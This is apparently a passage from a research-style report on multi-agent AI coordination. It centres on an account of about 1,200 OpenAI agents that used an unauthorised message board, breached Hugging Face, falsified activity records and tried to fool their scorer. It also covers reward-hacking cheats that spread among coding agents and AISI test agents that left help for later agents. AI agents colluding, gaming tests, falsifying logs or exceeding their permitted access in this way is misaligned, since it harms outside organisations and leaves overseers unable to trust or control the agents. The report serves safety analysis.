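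ALEM provides little evidence about the newest agents. The researchers tested no Claude models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Most of the models they tested scored so low that making coordination harder barely changed their results.

### What better team designs add

It is hard to tell whether a new team structure is better, because it often changes what the agents know as well as how they work together. If a team with a planner beats a single agent, for example, the reason may just be that the planner read more documents. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to avoid this problem by comparing five structures on 100 forecasting questions with the same model, tools and prompt template, and no web search.

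No two structures differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. But a sample of 100 questions can reveal only large differences, and the agents had little to gain by sharing information because they all had nearly the same information. The result casts doubt on whether any one structure is best in general, but the choice of structure could still matter a great deal when each agent knows something the others don't.

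An orchestrator can also add overhead. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a coding session with four subagents, in which the largest source of overhead seemed to be the orchestrator checking on the others. The evidence is weak, because the programmer got it by asking the orchestrator to criticise its own decisions. But the explanation is plausible, since an orchestrator has to read every progress report it asks for.

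Shared boards let agents learn from each other without going through a leader. Kilo, which offers a swarm product, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in swarms that shared a group chat. Kilo reports better results on hard problems at a lower total cost, because agents stopped duplicating work and quit once one of them had the answer. For example, if ten agents would each work for an hour but one finds the answer after 20 minutes, stopping the rest then cuts the total work from 10 hours to 3.3. Kilo has a commercial interest in the result, but the result fits with the earlier finding that GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated through a shared memory in all 50 test scenarios without being told to.

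This saving depends on the task needing only one good answer. A shared board may save nothing when agents have many separate things to find. When 45 of Anthropic's agents used a forum while searching for security flaws, they specialised and built their own tools. But in each project's core code, they found about as many flaws per token as agents that worked separately.

Developers can also train a model to direct other models. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes one that researchers at Sakana AI trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The Conductor learned useful coordination strategies from the rewards alone. It set records at the time on one test of difficult science questions and another of programming problems, which suggests that a model can learn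 to make good use of others. But a single agent can answer these questions, so the results don't show that the Conductor can manage a large project whose parts keep changing.

### Training for teamwork and its side effects

OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few subagents, give them parts of a job and exchange information with them. This training should reduce coordination losses, but it may also have taught the models to cooperate when they were supposed to work alone.

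After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed records of its models' reasoning during training and found rare cases in which agents without the collaboration tool had invented their own ways to communicate. Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system, often just as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, realised that other agents were present and began using the same system to collaborate. In a made-up but representative example from OpenAI, an agent writes a web address containing its answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another.

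OpenAI believes this behaviour first arose because the models had learned from the collaboration tool that working with other agents helps, and generalised this to settings without the tool. It says that training then reinforced the behaviour.

The evidence is suggestive at best. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This suggests that training strengthened the behaviour, but does not show what started it. OpenAI also says that the main model in the incident had trained while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. The model could have learned from the board itself that other agents were useful. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and compare how often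 each invents its own channel.

Anderson goes further, attributing to OpenAI the view that subagent training also encouraged deference. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links multi-agent training to the unauthorised communication, not to the agents' habit of adopting each other's goals. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for the evaluator METR, found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". They did not examine how this inclination arose in training, so their findings don't settle whether subagent training encouraged deference.

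What developers should do about this behaviour depends on its cause. Anderson would be less worried if it came mostly from training agents to work as subagents than if agents had learned more generally that recruiting others helps them succeed. A developer can change one kind of training, but an agent could learn the general lesson from almost any hard task. Anderson notes that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It would help to know whether Anthropic trains its models to be subagents in a similar way.

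OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but training agents to be wary can have side effects. According to Anderson, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. This evidence of a side effect is stronger than OpenAI's evidence for its own theory, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training, so either could have been responsible.

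Making agents more or less trusting across the board would therefore solve one problem but worsen another. A subagent needs to follow its orchestrator and ignore a stranger on a message board, even if both send the same instruction. To do that reliably, it needs a way to check who sent the instruction and whether the sender has authority over it.

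## Do coordination problems limit the harm a group of agents can do?

Coordination problems limit some kinds of harm much more than others. A group that has to carry out a long plan together can fail wherever one agent's work depends on another's. But a group that needs only one success, or whose members can each do damage separately, loses little by coordinating badly.

### Many linked steps

Suppose a harmful project has 20 steps. All of them have to work, and each works 95% of the time. The chance that the whole project works is

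0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If a different agent carries out each step, the project also has 19 handovers, in which one agent passes its results to the next. If each handover works 98% of the time, the chance falls to

0.95²⁰ × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 24%

Handovers that fail only one time in fifty therefore cut the group's chance of success by a third. Today's agents may well do worse. In *CooperBench*, pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. If handovers worked 90% of the time, the 20-step project would succeed only 5% of the time.

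Better agents would not remove this problem unless they also became better at handovers. If each step worked 99% of the time, one agent doing all 20 steps would succeed 82% of the time, but 20 agents doing one step each would succeed only 56% of the time if each handover worked 98% of the time.

There is some evidence that AI agents fail in roughly this way on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on software and research tasks fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks contain many subtasks, that failing any of them means failing the whole task, and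 that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether it does. For example, suppose the steps in half of all projects work 99% of the time and the steps in the other half work 80% of the time. Over 20 steps, the easy projects succeed 82% of the time and the hard ones 1%, which averages 41%. Multiplying the average step success rate of 89.5% over 20 steps would predict only 11%. The failure rate is constant within each project, but it would appear to fall over time because the projects that survive are mostly the easy ones. Multiplying an average step rate can therefore make a group look much less dangerous than it is, especially if the group can choose an easy project.

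The multiplication can also be too optimistic. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao compared a task with a version that had twice as many steps, measuring accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The models did worse on these early steps when the task was longer, largely because they had longer lists to read. Measuring each step separately would miss this effect. The effect might also give a team an advantage, since an agent that handles only part of a project may have less to read.

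### Ways around a long chain

These calculations assume one try per step. If an agent can recognise a failure and retry with the same 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both tries do, or 0.25% of the time. The chance that all 20 steps succeed is then 95%. If each handover also gets a second try, the overall chance of success is 94%, compared with 24% without retries. Retrying works only if failures are visible and do no lasting damage to the plan.

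Agents can also check each other's answers before acting on them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues had several agents propose each move, and accepted the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the vote is right with probability

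1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.95 and k = 3, each step succeeds 99.985% of the time, so a chain of 20 steps would succeed 99.7% of the time. The agents voted on both the move and the new position of the disks, so the vote also protected the information they passed on.

The system made no errors in over a million steps, so long chains of agents don't have to fail. But few harmful projects would suit the method so well. The researchers had already divided the puzzle into steps, and each step had a right answer that a program could match exactly. Voting also works only if the right answer is more popular than any wrong one. If most copies of a model prefer the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

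A group can avoid handovers if one agent can do the whole job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 linked steps, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). An agent that completed each step 95% of the time would finish 19% of its attempts, and it would need about 98% per step to finish half. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

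By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. A long chain of steps is no longer enough to stop the best models, at least in a simulation. Handovers between agents can limit only projects that are too large or too spread out for one agent.

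People can also do the coordinating themselves, and human attackers have already divided a campaign among AI agents.

### When one success is enough

Many harmful projects don't need every part to work. Suppose 100 agents each try to break into a system, and each has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The agents need no leader, messages or division of labour. This is what Steiner called a disjunctive task.

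The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. But copies of a model often fail together. Suppose that only one system in ten has a weakness these agents can find, and that each agent has a 20% chance against such a system. The average chance is still 2% per attempt. But when all 100 agents try the same system, at least one will almost certainly succeed if the system has the weakness, and none will if it doesn't, so the group's chance is about 10%. In the extreme case, where all the agents do exactly the same thing, the group's chance is 2%, the same as a single agent's.

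In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems that had each tried software tasks several times. In 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the task's length, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Some of the difference probably arises because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. Whatever the cause, repeating an attempt on a hard target helps a group of attackers less than the simple formula suggests.

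This protection is weaker if the group doesn't care which target it hits. If the 100 agents in the example each try a different, unrelated system, their attempts are independent again and the chance of at least one success returns to 87%. Agents with different instructions or models should also fail together less often. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more than its identical agents did, because they will have different histories.

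Defenders can also lower the odds by stopping the group after a failed attempt. Suppose the agents try one after another, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the whole group. Each attempt then has a 4.9% chance of getting the group stopped, so its chance of ever succeeding is at most 2/(2 + 4.9), or about 29%, however many agents it has. If all the agents act at once, the defenders have no time to react and this limit no longer applies. Anderson makes a similar point about real attacks, where working in parallel allows more actions before anyone responds.

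### Forty-five agents search for security flaws

Anthropic tested this kind of parallel work by having real agents search for security flaws. One group of 45 agents, running Claude Mythos Preview, shared a forum and searched 15 open-source software projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. Other agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the projects' core code.

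| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The agents with a forum appear to have been three times as efficient as the independent agents, but they could search anywhere. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, where the independent agents were not told to look. If we count all of the forum agents' tokens but only the flaws they found in the core code, they used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure.

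The remaining difference could be due to chance. At the swarm's rate in the core code, 6.5 million tokens would have yielded about 32 flaws instead of 21. The margin of error for a count of 21 runs from about 13 to 32, so the result is only just compatible with equal efficiency.

Even a clear advantage would not have shown that talking helped, because the agents with a forum also chose where to search, ran for longer and reviewed each other's work. To isolate the forum's effect, the researchers would have needed 45 agents with the same freedom but no way to communicate. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate. If its agents were learning from each other, we might expect them to speed up, but the easiest flaws would also run out, and the two effects could cancel out.

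The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only those 12 appeared in both sets of findings, but adding the independent agents' findings to the swarm's raised the total by only nine, to 275.

The experiment is much better evidence that parallel work avoids the limits on linked projects. Because no agent's findings depended on another's, dozens of agents kept finding new flaws without a visible slowdown. An attacker who needed a long list of flaws could apparently get one by running more agents, with or without a forum.

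But finding a flaw is only part of doing harm, and later steps may depend more on coordination. Anderson argues that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination than this experiment suggests, because an agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for. Anthropic also predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually beat independent search. Both claims are plausible, but this experiment doesn't test them.

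### Harm that spreads by imitation

Agents can also cause harm together by copying each other. They don't have to divide the work or hand anything over, because each agent does the whole harmful act itself. The total harm depends on how many agents copy the act.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among coding agents. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete properly. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

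When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. A program had labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains working code that another agent can learn from. When Vaid changed only whether a cheat was labeled accepted or rejected, agents copied it far more often when it was labeled accepted, so they also seem to have treated acceptance as permission.

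Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Imitation may not explain the whole increase, because in another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. All 12 networks had a planted cheater, so we can't tell how much cheating would have developed without one.

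The spread also had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

But this doesn't mean Claude models are generally immune. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents to cheat and showed their code to other models. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could try again after failing a test, in up to about a quarter of those cases.

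Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees k pieces of code that passed the tests, and then writes its own. The share of cheats among passing code is multiplied in each round by approximately

R = k × θ / u

Here θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k examples, and u is the agent's chance of passing when it sees none. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25, so a cheat that makes up 1% of the passing code grows to about 3% after five rounds. If the task is easier and u is 0.8, R falls to 0.625 and the cheat dies out because honest solutions displace it. Cheating should therefore spread most easily on tasks that agents find hard.

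*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about ideas that agents deliberately pass on. The researchers gave one agent an idea and instructions to spread it, then put that agent in contact with others. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Some spread through a team of six coding agents, and others passed along chains of agents whose conversations were wiped between meetings. But harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do often forgot to pass an idea on.

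A short warning in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, even after the researchers searched for ideas that could overcome the warning. In a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they could make an idea spread only by combining it with an ordinary computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited", and Anderson cites the study as evidence that this kind of spread is easy to prevent for now.

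The two sets of results can both be right, because an idea about AI supremacy distracts an agent from its task, while a cheat helps it get a passing score. Having a task therefore makes agents less likely to adopt the idea but gives them a reason to copy the cheat. The Hugging Face agents were also trying to score well, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

The effect of warnings also depends on the situation. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. But in small teams where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. All these agents had instructions that explicitly forbade cheating, so a rule against it is evidently not enough. An advance warning from the operator about copying other agents might work better, but Vaid did not test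 one.

Cheating on a faulty test is a minor harm, and agents may be less willing to copy something worse. The results on harmful ideas somewhat support this, but the models tested differ widely, so a group of particularly susceptible agents could behave very differently from the average.

### Which harms need the most coordination?

Harmful projects differ mainly in how much each agent's success depends on the others. The table runs from the least interdependent to the most.

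| How the agents' work fits together | Example | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Finding one way into a protected system | Attempts that fail together, and defenders who react to early failures |
| Separate harms add up | Sending fraudulent messages to many people | The number of agents and targets, and duplicated work |
| Agents copy each other | Cheating on assigned work | How readily agents imitate, and whether a warning reaches them in time |
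| One agent can finish a chain of steps | Breaking into AISI's simulated networks | How reliable that agent is |
| Different agents hold parts of a chain | A plan that needs several agents' separate access or information | Failed handovers |
| Agents keep changing each other's work | Running a large hidden operation for months while people try to stop it | Failed handovers, interference and out-of-date information |

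Coordination problems offer little protection in the first four rows of the table. They should matter most in the last two, where a group would face the same difficulties as the agents that shared a codebase or held separate pieces of a puzzle. This is an inference from how agents performed on assigned work, since nobody has tested them on a harmful project of that size. The table also leaves out the damage agents can do by clashing with each other, which needs no common project.

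The rows are not in order of severity. A single break-in could do enormous damage if it reached the right system, while a large hidden operation might achieve very little. A project can also move up the table as agents become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra could complete it without help. When one agent can do what previously required several, the work no longer involves handovers, so they no longer provide any protection.

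## What happened when 1,200 agents coordinated without permission?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its production systems but came no closer to their goal. OpenAI staff had seen agents using such a board weeks earlier, but the company did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

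### How the group formed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires an agent to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting July 7, each meant to work alone. According to the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, among other things.

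Some of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to find the board, presumably because they kept searching after the others had stopped.

On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help inside a shared software store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours, the group had also found a shortcut to the flags for all their tasks. But the agents had read a published description of the test and believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. Hundreds of agents with different tasks now had the same goal of convincing the scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. In the terms of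 Hammond and colleagues, they were jointly misaligned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

### Who gave the orders?

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task arrived. It had far more of its computing budget left, so the first agent sent over its notes and let it take over the research. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on July 9 to 5% on July 11 as other coordinators emerged.

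Its influence went further than those figures suggest, because agents passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Even so, most agents did not join the attack on anyone's orders. Among 100 that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check these labels in detail.)

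The attack spread mostly by example. When an agent first got private data out of Hugging Face early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Later that day, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board had joined in. Cheating spread similarly in Vaid's experiments, where agents copied a teammate's success, although the agents attacking Hugging Face also divided the work into what they called "lanes".

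The agents developed a small vocabulary to manage shared files and systems. An "owner" controlled a resource, HOLD was a request for others to wait, VETO blocked a plan and GO allowed it. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to change the file. The agent looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

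These rules occasionally restrained the group. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. But the rules could also remove an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on a real company's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as permission, although the sender had no authority to give any.

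Formal coordination, such as claiming a task or calling for a pause, made up only 5% of the about 75,000 messages and files that the investigators sorted by patterns in their text. Roughly half shared information or ideas, and a quarter asked for something. These shares are imprecise, since an answer to a question can also settle who does what.

The agents were also unusually willing to risk their own runs. Some experiments could end a volunteer's run, so coordinators had recruiters look for agents that had little budget left or expected to fail anyway. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing, which often happens in human teams.

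### Duplicated work and broken agreements

Several examples support the coordinator's complaint of "too many duplicate efforts". The founder of the main board didn't know that a different set of agents had opened another board about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The first mailbox never received a message. The second gradually caught on because agents needed a way to avoid reading a list of posts that had grown to 14 megabytes.

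Agents also interfered with each other. One found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, which would have made the job it was about to run do the wrong thing. Another complained that a teammate's programs on Hugging Face's servers were blocking its work and that the teammate had ignored requests to pause. A third proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered in time.

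The group also had trouble with trust. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages so that others could verify who had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

Bad information spread too. The machines that agents ran on sometimes restarted in waves, and agents wanted to know when to expect the next one. One agent thought it had spotted a pattern and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but no restart came at the predicted time. But the group sometimes corrected itself quickly. When an agent that volunteered to try forcing a restart never reported back, others concluded within ten minutes that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

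At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, but this doesn't show that the group needed its coordinators to function, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment and the agents had learned nothing useful about the scorer from the attack.

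The attack also continued after the coordinators had gone, though losing them may have slowed the group. According to OpenAI's timeline, several serious steps came later, including the download of private source code from Hugging Face early on July 13. By then, other agents were coordinating the remaining work.

### What did the group achieve?

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to some of its systems. They took four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. Along the way, they used an account on another company's service and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.

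Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone:

- **Information about the scorer.** An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so by itself it could never learn what happened next. Volunteers arranged for the others to receive some information after they had gone.
- **Easier tasks.** Agents built solvable versions of many of the impossible tasks.
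- **False records.** At least a dozen agents helped develop ways to falsify parts of their own activity records, and nearly a hundred others reproduced the results.
- **Shared tools.** Agents maintained common internet access and automatic reports of machine restarts.

The agents never got the evaluation to use their easier tasks, and there is no sign that they managed to erase earlier evidence of the shortcut. By July 13, they had found no general way to fool the scorer. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

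The project was also unnecessary. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had found on the first night. This was a correlated failure. The agents had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same description, so pooling what they knew could not correct it. An agent that submitted its flag anyway could not come back to tell the others that it had worked.

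The group failed completely at its own goal, but this did not protect Hugging Face. Coordination problems can limit harm that depends on a group's success. Here, the harm was a side effect of the agents' search, and their mistake made the search longer.

It is less clear how much the number of agents added to the harm. A few agents made the main breakthroughs. One found the working Hugging Face passwords and, a day later, the first way to extract private data. Another was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. Until then, the attack was close to a task that needs only one agent to succeed, and the board mainly helped by making each success available to all the agents. Afterwards, hundreds of agents could search the company's systems in parallel. OpenAI reports that they went from running code in one place to controlling parts of several clusters of machines in under 13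 hours.

To measure the board's effect, we would need to run the same agents with the same tasks and budgets but no way to communicate. The thousands of agents that never found the board are a poor comparison group because fewer of them had impossible tasks, and Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board. The incident therefore shows that a large, wasteful group can do serious damage, but we can't tell how much more damage the group did than its members would have done separately.

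### Who noticed, and when?

Signs of trouble appeared before the attack. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the same software store since May 12, and people at OpenAI came across the activity several times.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
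| June 27 | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the board |
| July 13 | Hugging Face found intruders and locked them out | It disclosed the attack on July 16 |
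| July 19 | An alert showed unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | The two companies connected the incidents |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June 27 alert. It is the most telling entry because the responders correctly worked out that agents were using a board and moving through the network, yet eight days later the leaders responsible for the next incident still did not recognise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's staff had failed to pool what they knew, which is the same failure that hidden-profile tests are designed to detect.

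The July 5 discovery is the best evidence that clumsy joint activity can expose a group of agents. The agents had used the software store so heavily that it crashed, which led responders to the break-in, and the agents lost their board. But the responders treated the break-in as a security flaw to repair. They restarted the tests on July 7, and agents built a new board the next day.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came from agents breaking into its own research systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Some of those agents ran a different internal model and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A group can therefore benefit from its members' work after they have stopped running, so removing the agents but not what they left behind may not be enough.

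Several safeguards were off or missing. OpenAI had disabled the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. It also didn't use its monitors that read models' private reasoning on these tests, though it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

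OpenAI's claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made it after improving its monitors specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It gives no false-alarm rate, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, people received a correct alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

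Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 activity records they examined, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the records the investigators received.

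The agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how easily people would find a group determined to stay secret. Some agents refused to take part, but only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did.

### Agents that left help for their successors

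Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute found a smaller case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left there. Later agents found and used these. AISI doesn't say whether all of those agents ran Mythos 5. The coordination was much more limited than on OpenAI's board, with no sign of a leader or a large division of labour, but it shows that a public note can be enough for agents to begin working together.

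AISI's security team noticed the activity on July 28, when monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25. As at OpenAI, the alert came from general security monitoring, not from tools designed to watch the agents' conduct. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

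The conditions resembled OpenAI's in some ways. AISI had turned off the hacking filters, and mistakes in some prompts made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. However, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so these agents had not escaped. Some also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the misbehavior.

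### Outlier or warning?

OpenAI's public post calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, but its technical report calls it "an outlier scenario". The report says the incident combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their tasks. Both descriptions could be true, since a rare event can reveal what agents can do, but they differ on how often we should expect something similar.

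The conditions were probably unusual. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, the test asked them to hack software, and they all believed they faced the same scorer. Agents working for different customers would rarely share such a strong interest. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its consumer products.

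A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in 25 would break into a system it should leave alone. Among 20,000 agents, that is 800. A hundredfold reduction would still leave eight, and the main board began with one agent's request for help.

The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in training was missing a file of protein data and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The AISI case involved another company's model. Neither case approached the scale of July, but together they make it unlikely that unsanctioned coordination was peculiar to ExploitGym or to one OpenAI model. AISI urges caution, because it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure how far its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

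OpenAI argues that organisations should stop assuming that human limits on attention and coordination will constrain a sophisticated attack. The incident supports part of this. Hundreds of agents joined a shared project within hours, which few human groups could do. But they also blocked each other's work and spent days solving a problem that did not exist, so they still had trouble coordinating.

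The independent investigation has limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They believe they had over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13, and their AI tools traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one. But they did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse, or what happened after July 13. They also could not run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

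The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group under study look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but descriptions of how well the agents worked together are less so.

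## Can coordination failures cause harm on their own?

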